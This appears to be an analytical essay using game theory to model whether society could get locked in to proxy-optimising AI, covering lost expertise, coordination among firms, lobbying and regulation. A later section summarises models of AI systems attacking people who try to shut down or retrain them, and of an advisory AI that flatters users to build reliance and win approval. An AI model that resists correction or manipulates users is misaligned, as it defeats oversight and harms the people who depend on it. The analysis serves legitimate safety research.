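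Hila's case for lock-in rests more on argument than on derivation. The prisoner's dilemma between careful and careless users follows from payoffs that Hila assumes. Other formulas relate the state of society to people's habits, their social networks and the rules of institutions, but Hila doesn't specify the functions in them, so they can't be used to predict when lock-in would occur. Hila supports the claim of high switching costs by analogy with someone who would like more privacy but stays with familiar online services because leaving is too much trouble.

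Hila considers lock-in only one of the plausible outcomes. A minority of users might keep checking AI's work and prevent everyone else from giving up on checking, or institutions might require people to document their sources. Hila adds that lock-in could become unstable if undetected errors accumulate.

### Experts who never get trained

A profession would lose its expertise if its members retired without trained replacements, even if no expert forgot anything. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this danger the "Missing Junior Loop". Junior staff learn by doing routine work alongside experts, who show them which details matter. When AI takes over that work, the juniors who would later have checked AI's results never learn how.

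Catalini, Hui and Wu represent this with an equation for the stock of human expertise, $S$. With the symbol $\mu$ for the rate at which expertise disappears, it is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \delta\,T_e^{\gamma}\,(T_m + \sigma T_{sim})^{1-\gamma} - \mu S.$$

People build expertise by spending time in education ($T_e$), on routine work ($T_m$) and practising in simulations ($T_{sim}$). $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, measures how realistic the simulations are, and $\delta$ measures how productive all this learning is. The exponent $\gamma$ is high in fields where theory matters most and low in fields people learn mainly by doing. Because the equation multiplies education by practice, extra schooling can't replace practice that has disappeared altogether.

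Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\gamma$ is 0.3 and AI takes over 90% of the routine work. Without simulations, expertise eventually falls to 20% of its former level. But if $\mu$ is 5% a year, expertise is still at 69% after ten years. Because most of the loss comes later, much of the correction window could pass before anyone notices a shortage. If trainees spent as many hours in simulations as they used to spend on routine work, and $\sigma$ were 0.5, expertise would settle at about 70% instead of 20%.

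A firm may stop training juniors even if it foresees the shortage. Suppose training someone costs 50 and creates 200 of value for whichever firm later employs them. If the trainee is equally likely to end up at any of five firms, the firm that pays for the training can expect only 40 in return. The firm would still train juniors if they accepted lower pay in exchange, and Catalini, Hui and Wu expect a shift in that direction, with juniors paying for practice instead of earning while they learn.

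They also think that today's experts will help to replace themselves, because their corrections to one AI system can become training data for the next. Experts as a group might do better to withhold this knowledge, but each of them gains by selling it, since someone else would sell it otherwise. As with the junior posts, individually reasonable choices reduce the number of people who could later take the work back.

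Catalini, Hui and Wu cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues as evidence that the process has begun. That research found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer entry-level jobs do not yet mean fewer experts, and with the numbers above, any fall in the number of experts would take years to show.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, which suggests that people learn less when AI does their practice for them. Students who practised mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than students without it, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that offered hints written with teachers' help instead of simply giving answers. This group's practice scores were 127% higher than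 those of students without AI, and the harm in the exam largely disappeared.

The experiment supports Catalini, Hui and Wu's hope that well-designed practice with AI can replace some of the experience that automation removes. But the school chose the exercises to teach mathematics, whereas a firm gives juniors routine work mainly because it needs the work done. Once AI can do that work more cheaply, juniors will keep getting practice only if someone else wants them to learn.

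## Whether society could act together to change course

A firm that would not pay to train juniors or keep human review if it were acting alone might do so if its rivals did the same. In the one-round adoption game, such an agreement collapses because each firm earns more by breaking it. But real firms compete year after year, so each can decide whether to keep to the agreement based on what the others have done.

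### Restraint among rivals who meet every year

In the five-firm version of that game, a firm that deploys a proxy-optimising system gains 3 and causes 10 of harm, split equally among all five firms. Each firm earns 0 if all refrain and −7 if all deploy, while a firm that deploys alone earns 1. Suppose the firms receive these payoffs every year, and each refrains until any firm deploys, then deploys every year after that.

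Let $\delta$ be the value a firm places today on one unit of profit a year from now. A firm that breaks ranks gains 1 this year and loses 7 in every later year, a loss worth $7\delta/(1-\delta)$ today. It therefore holds back if

$$1 \le \frac{7\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{1}{8}.$$

Most firms value next year's profit at far more than an eighth of this year's. The threat is also believable, since deploying is each firm's best choice once it expects the others to deploy. If all the firms retaliated by deploying for only one year, rather than forever, and then went back to refraining, the threat would still deter any firm with a $\delta$ of at least 1/7.

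Repeated play makes restraint possible but not certain. It is also an equilibrium for every firm to deploy every year, and an industry already doing so would have to agree on a date to stop. Restraint also requires the firms to expect to keep interacting. If they all knew which year would be the last, they would deploy in that year whatever had happened before. They would then have nothing to lose by deploying the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

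The number of firms matters less than in the one-round game. With 100 firms, restraint requires a $\delta$ of at least about 0.29, and the required $\delta$ never exceeds 0.3 however many firms there are. This assumes that every firm sees any deployment and responds to it, which is hard to achieve. If rivals take $T$ years to notice, the firm that deploys gains 1 in each of those years, and the requirement becomes $\delta^T \ge 1/8$.

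| Years before rivals notice and respond | Lowest $\delta$ at which firms hold back |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.90 |

A chief executive who may soon leave, and so has a $\delta$ of only 0.7, would deploy if discovery took six years. Discovery could easily take that long with proxy-optimising systems, because outsiders can't readily tell whether a company's managers review its decisions or merely sign them. Firms may also retaliate against a deployment that never took place, if buyers lose trust in the industry for an unrelated reason and firms can't tell that deployment wasn't the cause.

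New entrants cause a different problem, because a sixth firm that enters, deploys and leaves within the year gains 1.33 and escapes the retaliation. Retaliation hurts only the firms that stay, so the established firms would have to either tolerate such entrants or keep harming themselves by retaliating.

Retaliation is also much less useful if the first firm can't reverse its deployment, perhaps because it has dismissed its reviewers and its exit cost is too high. The other four firms then lose 2 a year each if they keep refraining and 7 a year each if they all retaliate, so they will probably tolerate the deployment if they can talk to one another. A firm that foresees this expects to gain 1 every year, which gives it good reason to deploy first.

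A law could fix some of these weaknesses by requiring disclosure, binding newcomers and forbidding the first move, but enough people would have to support it.

### A reform that voters reject and would later have kept

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed how a majority can vote down a policy that would benefit a majority. Its example is about trade but applies equally well to a vote on restoring human review.

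Suppose 100 people vote on a reform that would bring each of them either a gain of 1 or a loss of 1. Forty know that they would gain. Of the other 60, 20 would gain and 40 would lose, but none of them can tell which group they belong to. Each of the 60 therefore has a one in three chance of gaining and an expected loss of a third of a unit, so the reform fails by 60 votes to 40. If it had passed, the 60 people who gained would have wanted to keep it.

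The voters in this example are rational and not afraid of risk. They all know that the reform would produce 60 winners, and are uncertain only about whether they would be among them.

The same kind of uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a bad reform. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, 10 voters out of 100 know they will gain 0.3 each. Among the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, which gives each of the 90 a small expected gain of 0.015. Everyone votes in favour, and afterwards 70 people want to repeal the reform. They can correct this mistake because people find out how they have fared and can vote again. When voters reject a good reform, they learn nothing new, so they reject it again. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that the uncertainty favours the status quo.

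Their examples are Taiwan and South Korea in the 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. In each case an authoritarian government opened up trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's firmest defender. The pattern fits the model, but it gives little reason to hope that a democracy could do the same.

A trial period might not help. The 60 doubtful voters know that a majority would choose to keep the reform after it, so they would see voting for the trial as voting for the reform itself. A pilot scheme in another city might help more, if it showed which kinds of people gain.

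Clarke's "genuine ambiguity" is a broader uncertainty about whether society as a whole is better or worse off with proxy-optimising systems. Fernandez and Rodrik's voters agree about the total effect of reform and still can't act on it. In Clarke's scenario, people would be unsure both about the total effect and about whether they themselves would gain. The published figures would look excellent, so the 60 might put their own chance of gaining from reform well below one in three, and some of the 40 might doubt that they would gain.

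This bias does not always arise, however. Ciccone (2001), in a reply also called *Resistance to Reform*, pointed out that if every voter is equally uncertain, uncertainty blocks only policies that would lower total income. He also found that reform can last longer than Fernandez and Rodrik's examples suggest, because people move into the activities that benefit from it and then vote to keep it. Some of them would have opposed the reform had they known from the start how they would fare.

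People's investment in an existing system could work for or against human review. If a government restored human review, the people who trained as reviewers would defend it. But AI systems are likely to be in place before that happens, and people will already have built careers and businesses around them. Ciccone describes a related model by Coate and Morris in which firms make costly changes to benefit from a policy and then press politicians to keep it, even though voters would be better off without it.

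### Paying for inaction

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994) is the standard economic model of such pressure. Organised groups offer a government contributions that depend on the policy it chooses. The government cares about the contributions it receives, $C$, and about the welfare of everyone in the country, $W$, and maximises

$$C + aW,$$

where $a$ is the weight it gives to welfare. Groups are willing to pay up to what a policy is worth to them. The government therefore ends up acting as though each unit of an organised group's welfare counted $1 + a$, and each unit of anyone else's counted $a$.

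If the firms in the adoption game bear all the harm themselves, they have no reason to capture the regulator, because all five lose when all five deploy and they would pay for a ban. Capture becomes a danger when most of the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose the public bears 8 of the 10 units of harm from each system. When all five firms deploy, the industry gains 5 in total and the public loses 40. A ban would raise total welfare by 35, but the firms would pay up to 5 to prevent it. They succeed only if the government cares so little about welfare that $35a$ is less than 5, which requires $a$ to be below 1/7.

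Now suppose the public still loses 40, but officials can see only 6 of it because the rest does not appear in any statistics. The ban then appears to raise welfare by only 1, so the firms can block it whenever $a$ is below 5, and with a far smaller payment. Ambiguity therefore makes capture cheaper, a connection that is easy to miss when Clarke's mechanisms are listed separately.

The public could make a counter-offer if it were organised, but a loss of 40 spread over a million people gives none of them much reason to pay for a campaign. Fernandez and Rodrik describe this as the usual explanation for failed reforms, in which a few people benefit greatly from the status quo and the many who lose by it each hope that somebody else will lobby.

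Clarke's example of climate policy fits the pattern. Five oil companies spent €251 million on lobbying the European Union from 2010 onwards, while the costs of warming fell on people worldwide. Scientists did not reach a consensus on the human contribution to warming until the 1990s, and some people still dispute it. The amount spent does not show how much the companies changed the law, though. In the model, even a small payment may sway officials who see little harm in doing nothing.

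### Developers, users and regulators

Regulators have interests of their own, and users can refuse to buy. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), by Zainab Alalawi, Paolo Bova and colleagues, models developers, users and regulators with selection dynamics, in which members of each group copy the more successful members of their own group.

A small example with invented numbers shows how developers, users and regulators interact. A developer earns 10 if people use its product, spends 3 if it takes precautions, and pays a fine of 5 if it takes none and the regulator enforces the rules. Users gain 4 from a safe product and lose 4 from an unsafe one. A regulator receives 2 in funding if people use the products it oversees, and spends 1 if it enforces the rules.

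When regulators enforce the rules, a safe developer earns 7 and an unsafe one earns 5, so precautions spread. But a regulator keeps 2 if it doesn't enforce the rules and 1 if it does, so lax regulation spreads too. Unsafe developers then earn 10, precautions disappear, and users eventually stay away, which leaves everyone with a payoff of zero.

Alalawi and colleagues find two ways to change course. Governments can reward regulators that do their job well, which works if the technology is not too risky for users. Or users can refuse products that no effective regulator oversees. In the example, a lax regulator then gets nothing while a strict one keeps 1, so strict enforcement spreads and developers take precautions. This works only if enforcement is cheap enough and users can tell a strict regulator from a lax one.

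The second remedy could fail for proxy-optimising systems. In the model, users stop using products that harm them. But a hospital that buys a system to reduce waiting times may be pleased with it while patients receive worse care, and a company that uses AI to choose its staff never hears from the good applicants it rejected. The developer, the buyer and the lax regulator would all do well, so none of them would be under selection pressure to change.

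In their survey of social physics, Han and colleagues note that few people have tried to quantify what AI regulation would achieve. They also argue that AI differs from a nuclear arms race because many of its most severe risks may fall first on developers and their immediate users. That would make regulation easier, since developers would want some of it for their own protection. This argument is reasonable for sudden accidents, but climate change seems a closer comparison for slow damage that falls mainly on third parties. Han and colleagues distinguish AI from climate change too, arguing that everyone shares climate risks while AI developers face more individual ones.

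### What two laws coordinate

Governments have passed binding rules on AI. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in any of the bloc's 27 countries, including newcomers and foreign firms, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of informal restraint. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break this ban risk fines of up to 7% of their worldwide turnover.

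The Act comes closest to protecting human review by requiring that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and to override or stop them. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months, as part of a package meant to lighten the burden on business. Countries that worry about falling behind are tempted, as firms are, to relax a shared rule.

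California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. This gives rivals and regulators some of the information they need to sustain restraint in a repeated game. But the law defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so a gradual decline in the quality of care at thousands of hospitals would not qualify.

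Neither law limits the share of decisions an organisation may delegate to AI, or requires it to keep enough skilled people to do the work without AI. The laws are good evidence that competition does not make joint action impossible, but much weaker evidence that governments would act together against a harm that builds up slowly while the measured results improve.

Delay could also erode governments' ability to act. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that visible crises draw money and analysts away from slow-moving problems until institutions lack the expertise to contest AI decisions. In Sahoo's simulation, this loss of expertise becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if governments set up formal ways to challenge the decisions and reserve some attention for high-impact problems. The mechanism is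 plausible, but the timescales deserve little weight because they are not based on observed institutions.

### When AI systems are players too

In the models so far, only people and organisations make strategic choices. Modelling Clarke's last mechanism, opposition from the AI systems, requires a game in which the systems choose too. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) presents one. The paper is about violent conflict with highly capable AI systems rather than lock-in to a proxy, but its game covers what happens when people try to take back control.

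People and the AI systems can each attack or ignore the other side. An attack by people includes shutting the systems down, retraining them or bringing them under total control. An attack by the AI systems is anything that might stop people from pursuing their own goals. The AI systems' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | People ignore the AI systems | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems ignore people | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
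| AI systems attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack, although peace would be worth three times as much to each. Salib and Goldstein chose the payoffs to reflect the assumptions that the winner takes the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of them, and striking is better than being struck. They acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game.

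Salib and Goldstein also assume that the AI systems have goals that conflict with people's, can anticipate what people will do, and have moderate power. People could switch off weaker systems, and much stronger ones would be at little risk from an attack. They argue that existing law pushes people and AI systems towards conflict because an AI system is its owner's property. A company gains by replacing a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%, while the risk of retaliation falls on anyone who might take the company's side.

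A legal right not to be deleted might remove the conflict, but only if a one-sided attack is worth enough to leave both sides better off. Suppose such an attack is worth 5,000, and the right guarantees AI systems 1,500 of it if they obey people who exploit them, leaving people with 3,500. The systems would prefer this to the 1,000 they get from fighting, and people would prefer it to the 3,000 they get from leaving the systems alone. If the attack were worth only 3,999, no division would work, because the systems would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000.

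Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Courts could not enforce a promise not to attack, because the winner of a war would control them, but they could enforce small bargains, such as computing power in return for a new vaccine. An attack would end all further trade. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. As with firms, this works only if neither side knows which round will be the last.

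Their calculation counts distant exchanges as fully as immediate ones. They say that discounting the future would in general only increase the number of exchanges required, but it can also make attacking worth more than trading, however long the trade lasts. If each exchange is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, endless trade is worth $3/(1-\delta)$ in total, which exceeds 5,000 only when $\delta$ is above 0.9994. With a discount of 10% a year, the two sides would have to trade at least 176 times a year for trade to be worth more than attacking.

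Trade does not remove the bad equilibrium either, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If lasting trade were worth 6,000 to each side, a side would choose it only if it thought the other was at least as likely to keep the peace as to attack. Contracts can turn the dilemma into a problem of trust, which is easier to solve, but the two sides could still end up attacking each other.

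People must also continue to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many others do, because even an AI system that is better at everything might gain by leaving some tasks to people. They accept that the argument fails if human labour loses all its value to the systems. Clarke's account of New Zealand is a reason for caution, because trade there kept the peace only while both sides needed it. Māori tribes sold land for guns and tools, and trade at first made them better off. Each tribe needed guns because its rivals had them, but the sales gave the British the land and numbers to take much of the remaining land through broken agreements, confiscation and war.

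The game only partly fits Clarke's question. Clarke's policing system would not fight for its survival or sign a contract, because it plans no further than the end of the day, but a broader system told to raise profits over several years might. The game also treats humanity as one player that can decide to attack or trade, but as noted earlier, firms, voters and governments can't easily decide anything together.

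### An adviser that people stop checking

An AI system need not fight anyone to make a change of course less likely. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a system that can only give advice, which its user is always free to ignore. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the user's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round the adviser can give its most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more reliant, for example by flattery. If reliance doesn't fade, an answer of the second kind changes it to

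$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = \varepsilon + \eta(1-\varepsilon),$$

where $\eta$ measures how strongly the answer builds reliance.

The adviser's reward is the user's approval, which is itself a proxy for good advice. Users who rely on the adviser question it less and rate it more highly, so each unit of $\varepsilon$ adds $\alpha$ to the approval in every round. Building reliance costs the adviser $c$ in approval now. Starting from no reliance, it gains about $\alpha\eta$ in every later round, so in an endless relationship it is worth doing if

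$$\delta > \frac{c}{c+\alpha\eta},$$

where $\delta$ is the weight the adviser gives to the next round. In Oberman's example, with $\alpha = 1$, $c = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the threshold is about 0.91.

The length of the relationship can therefore change what the same adviser does. When $\delta$ is 0.95 and a session lasts 15 rounds, an adviser that builds reliance in the first round loses 0.1 in that round and gains 0.097 over the other 14, so its best strategy is to give helpful answers throughout. With 16 rounds the later gain rises to 0.102, and the best strategy is to start by building reliance. If the relationship never ended, the adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds and stop when the user followed its advice about 47% of the time. With a $\delta$ of 0.99, it would stop at about 90%.

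This kind of opposition requires much less of an AI system than Salib and Goldstein's game does. The adviser has only a reward for approval and enough patience, with no wish to survive or plan to resist reform. The user's goals don't change, and the user may be satisfied at every step.

Oberman uses the model to compare safeguards. A check at launch that limits how far any one message can move the user is useless, because a message can never move behaviour by more than the user's current reliance, and that reliance grows. A firm cap on $\varepsilon$ limits how much control the user can lose from then on, but doesn't reverse the effects of advice already taken. Wiping the adviser's influence every 15 rounds would remove its incentive to build reliance in the example, but it would not protect someone who trusts the adviser heavily from the start, and it would remove the benefits of a long memory.

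The model is deliberately simple, and its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates from real assistants. It leaves out users who treat advice as evidence and form their own plans. It also leaves out the loss of skill through disuse, and Oberman notes that neither the cap nor the reset would prevent that loss.

Oberman's guarantees hold for one person and one adviser, and they require someone outside the relationship to enforce the limit. A whole society may have no such outsider, because the officials who would set a limit on AI influence, and the voters who would elect them, may themselves be consulting AI advisers about whether a limit is needed.

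## From a model to a probability of lock-in

Officials who consult AI advisers might still limit AI influence, but later than they should. Whether the delay locks people in depends on how quickly leaving becomes harder while the officials wait. We can't determine this from a list of equilibria, because it doesn't include timing or how likely the assumed payoffs are.

### What an equilibrium leaves out

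In the five-firm adoption game, where each firm gains 3 by deploying a proxy-optimising system, all five deploy as long as each system does less than 15 of harm in total. Suppose the firms know how much harm each system does, but a forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 20. The forecaster should then put the chance that the firms deploy at 67%. This is also the chance that they make themselves worse off, because every level of harm in the range exceeds the gain of 3. The 67% depends on the range the forecaster chose, since the game only determines which levels of harm lead to deployment.

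If a game has several equilibria, the one it reaches also depends on where it starts. In the example based on Banerjee and Wang's model, firms replaced their staff once fewer than half of all firms still had any. If the share of firms with staff is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 80% when the technology arrives, the market has a 25% chance of tipping towards replacement. If better automation moves the tipping point to 60%, the chance rises to 50%.

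The way developers introduce a system may also affect which equilibrium a society reaches. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that a powerful AI system changes which strategies pay, what people can observe and how others adapt. Near a tipping point, the outcome could therefore depend on details that a payoff table doesn't show, such as the timing and scale of deployment or the design of the interface.

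### An illustration with a closing window

The next example combines the adoption game with a rising exit cost and a delayed response. All its numbers are invented.

All five firms have deployed, and each earns −7 a year instead of the 0 it would earn if they had all kept human review. A coordinated return, through a law or a binding agreement, would therefore gain each firm 7 a year. If a firm values each year's profit at 0.9 of the previous year's, the return is worth

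$$\frac{7}{1-0.9} = 70.$$

Each firm's exit cost starts at 10 and rises by 8 a year, as reviewers leave, training courses close and suppliers redesign their software around AI. It reaches 70 after 7.5 years. During this period, called the correction window, a coordinated return to human review is still worth its exit cost. Afterwards, the firms would still prefer human review, but not enough to pay the exit cost.

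Now suppose that a coordinated response arrives at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a year, so that a rate of 0.1 means an average wait of ten years. If a return is worth $V$, and the exit cost starts at $c$ and rises by $k$ a year, the probability that the response comes too late is

$$P = e^{-\lambda (V-c)/k}.$$

| Yearly rise in exit cost | Correction window | Lock-in at a response rate of 0.1 | Lock-in at a response rate of 0.3 |
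|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.5 years | 47% | 11% |
| 4 | 15 years | 22% | 1% |

For given values of $V$ and $c$, the probability of lock-in depends only on the ratio of $\lambda$ to $k$, so it would stay the same if AI made everything, including lawmaking, happen twice as fast. But Trivedi and colleagues expect the speeds to differ, because developers can change an AI system in days, while laws, skills and social norms take much longer to change. Clarke was unsure whether faster progress would be better or worse, because slow damage may produce no "warning shots" that people notice, while fast damage may leave no time to act on them. On balance, Clarke thought faster progress was perhaps worse, since institutions move slowly even after a warning.

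Other changes to the illustration matter as much as the two in the table. Each row below changes one thing in the version with a 47% chance of lock-in.

| Change | Time left for a response | Probability of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 years | 47% |
| Firms value next year's profit at 0.95 of this year's | 16.3 years | 20% |
| Firms value next year's profit at 0.8 of this year's | 3.1 years | 73% |
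| Nobody can see the harm for the first five years | 2.5 years | 78% |
| A return takes two years to carry out | 5.5 years | 58% |
| The harm worsens, so the value of a return rises by 5 a year | 20 years | 14% |
| The exit cost stops rising at 60 | No limit | 0% |

Late evidence does the most damage here, and evidence is likely to come late when a proxy at first rises along with the true goal. Trivedi and colleagues connect this with the Collingridge dilemma (Collingridge, 1980), in which a technology is already entrenched and hard to correct by the time its consequences are undeniable.

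The last row may also be realistic. In the earlier example based on Catalini, Hui and Wu's equation, human expertise levelled off at 20% of its former stock, and an exit cost that depended mostly on expertise might level off too. A forecaster who assumed the cost would keep rising steadily would then predict lock-in when there would only be a long and expensive delay.

Worse harm makes lock-in less likely in this illustration, because people will pay more to escape it. If each firm gained only 2 a year by going back, going back would be worth 20, the window would close after 15 months and the probability of lock-in would be 88%. People are most easily trapped in states that are only somewhat bad, so a forecast should give the size of the loss along with its probability.

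### Averaging over what nobody knows

A forecaster who thinks the response rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 should average the two resulting probabilities of lock-in, 47% and 11%, which gives 29%. Putting the average rate of 0.2 into the formula gives only 22%, which is too low because a rate of 0.1 raises the probability above 22% by more than a rate of 0.3 lowers it.

The response rate and the rate of growth in exit cost may also be correlated, because a technology that spreads through an economy quickly might both raise exit costs faster and weaken the institutions that would respond. If the two values of each rate are equally likely and the rates are independent, the four probabilities in the first table average 20%. If fast growth always came with a slow response, the average would be 24%.

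All these figures assume that the firms have deployed and that deployment has harmed them. If a forecaster put the chance of widespread deployment at 80%, and the chance of serious harm given deployment at 40%, the 47% would fall to 15%.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

| Input | Closest available evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from a return | Audits and surveys that compare a proxy with its goal | A measure of the neglected goal over time |
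| Weight on future profit | Firms' investment decisions | How far ahead the responsible managers look |
| Exit cost at the start | Wages and training budgets | The cost of changing contracts, software and rules |
| Growth in exit cost | Studies of skill loss | How long recovery takes, and losses across whole professions |
| Response rate | Histories of regulation | A list of past cases that includes the failures |

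Growth in exit cost has attracted the most research. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) presents a model of skill and delegation much like Huang and Vishnoi's, with rates of forgetting fitted to published studies. The last column of the table below extends three of these rates to a full year in which people delegate everything.

| Skill | Fitted rate of forgetting | Implied loss after a year |
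|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 2% a week | 65% |
| Finding one's way without GPS | 1% a month | 11% |
| Flying an airliner | 0.2% a month | 2% |

A forecaster who used the first rate would expect the correction window to close many times sooner than one who used the last. None of the three rates is reliable. Each was fitted to a single measured decline, so Park and colleagues had no data left to check the fit. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill. The colonoscopy rate wrongly assumes that the doctors delegated everything. It also assumes that the decline reflects lost skill, which is uncertain.

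Park and colleagues also predict that skill collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of expert ability, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They acknowledge that the evidence so far supports their decay rates but not the threshold. The claim about centuries is doubtful even within the model, where a society that gave up AI entirely would relearn slowly at first and then faster. When the researchers cut the capacity for relearning to a twenty-fifth of its highest value, recovery took only 2.8 times as long.

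The model is more useful for comparing policies. In simulations with AI at 90% of expert ability, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks unaided roughly doubled the skill that remained, from 0.16 to 0.31 on a scale of 0 to 1. In the closing-window illustration, a rule that halved the growth of the exit cost would cut the chance of lock-in from 47% to 22%, even though governments would act no sooner.

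### How hard the state is to leave

After the correction window closes, a planned return is no longer worthwhile. People might still escape lock-in by accident, for example if several organisations dropped their AI systems at the same time for unrelated reasons. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models this kind of accident by adding random deviations to selection dynamics. Players mostly adopt whatever has been working, but occasionally one does something else. No state then lasts for ever, though some take many more simultaneous deviations to leave than others. As deviations become rarer, the population spends almost all its time in the state that is hardest to leave, which game theorists call stochastically stable.

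An example in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) shows how this can favour a bad state. The payoffs are from the paper, but the labels are added here for illustration. Each cell shows what a firm earns from dealing with one other firm.

| | The other firm keeps human review | The other firm delegates |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps human review | 8 | 0 |
| This firm delegates | 4 | 6 |

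A firm earns the most by keeping human review if more than 60% of the other firms keep it. A large population leaves universal human review only if slightly over 40% of firms switch to delegation at once, and it leaves universal delegation only if slightly over 60% switch to human review at once. The second event is much rarer, so in the long run nearly all firms delegate and earn 6, although each would earn 8 if all kept human review.

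An accidental escape from lock-in lasts only if the better state also sustains itself. It does not in the one-round adoption game, where deployment is a dominant strategy, so any firm that stopped would soon start again. Stochastic stability is therefore relevant only where human review is a firm's better choice once enough others have returned to it, as in the table above.

Suppose, more optimistically, that an industry of ten organisations would tip back if four of them deviated in the same year, and that each independently has a 5% chance of deviating in any year. The chance of at least four deviating is then about 1 in 1,000 per year, or roughly 10% over a century. If 40 out of 100 organisations had to deviate, the yearly chance would be about 6 in $10^{26}$. The required proportion is 40% in both cases, but independent deviations are far less likely to reach it in the larger group.

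Under Sienicki and Sienicki's test, even a long interruption of human control does not count as permanent disempowerment. A loss of control with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending each year would fail the test, even though most people living under it would die before it ended.

### Shocks, coalitions and small steps

These probabilities depend heavily on the deviation rate, and Bergin and Lipman showed that the predicted long-run outcome can too. Following their example, suppose firms deviate with probability $\varepsilon$ when most of them delegate, but only $\varepsilon^a$ when most keep human review, perhaps because they are content and have little reason to experiment. If $a$ is above 1.5, a large population with rare deviations spends nearly all its time with human review, which reverses the original result. More generally, Bergin and Lipman proved that a suitable choice of deviation rates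 can support any long-run outcome that was possible without deviations.

Their reasoning about experiments offers some hope, since unhappy firms may try more alternatives. A high exit cost would discourage them. If it cut each firm's yearly chance of deviating from 5% to 1%, the chance that four out of ten deviate in the same year would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500,000.

Deviations may also have a common cause. Suppose a crisis, such as a scandal or a long AI outage, happens one year in 20 on average and gives every organisation a 50% chance of deviating that year. The chance in other years is 2.6%, which keeps the overall average at 5%. Four or more of the ten organisations then deviate together about once in 24 years. With 100 organisations, 40 or more do so about once in 20 years, so having more organisations no longer makes the bad state more stable. But a crisis has this effect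 only if it exposes the neglected goal. A recession could have the opposite effect, by forcing the firms that still have human reviewers to lay them off.

Organisations can also decide to move together. *Coalitional stochastic stability* argues that the standard model can give unrealistic results in games where groups can do this. A trade association or a regulator can change the behaviour of four organisations with one decision. Nationalisation, for example, replaced the many owners of Britain's coal wagons with one. A coalition of organisations that profit from AI could also block a return.

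Escape is easier still if the change can happen in two steps and the first is stable on its own. Suppose that two organisations out of ten can restore and sustain human review together, perhaps because their customers insist on it, and that two more then complete the change. If each organisation has an independent 5% chance of switching each year, the expected wait for both steps is about 29 years, compared with almost 1,000 years for four switching at once. A profession or region that keeps human review alive could therefore help reverse lock-in more than its size suggests, provided it can survive while everyone else delegates.

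### Historical checks

In the absence of data, past cases offer a rough check on whether societies get stuck in this way. Clarke considered three.

Farming is the best example of a change that becomes harder to reverse over time. Farming communities grew faster than their hunter-gatherer neighbours and displaced them, so each community had a reason to take up farming. According to the research Clarke relies on, which others dispute, farming made life worse on average for thousands of years through epidemics, heavier labour and a poorer diet. After some generations a community could hardly go back, because hunting and gathering would not have fed its larger population and many of the old skills had probably been lost. It is much less clear that farmers wanted to go back. If they didn't, farming was a lasting harmful change but not lock-in as defined here.

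The British colonisation of New Zealand is a better example of opposition. In 1769 Māori were the only people there, and about 540 chiefs later signed the Māori version of a treaty that they knew would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money, and by 1872 the British had substantial influence over its future. Many Māori would have given up a great deal to reverse this, but only the people who gained from the land could have agreed to a reversal. A model in which all the players suffer equally, like the closing-window illustration, leaves out that obstacle.

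Climate change is mainly evidence about delay. Competition, lobbying and doubt slowed the response, as Clarke's first three mechanisms would predict. But Clarke notes that the irreversible part comes from physics, not from dependency or anyone's resistance. Countries can still replace their power stations, even if they can't quickly undo the warming.

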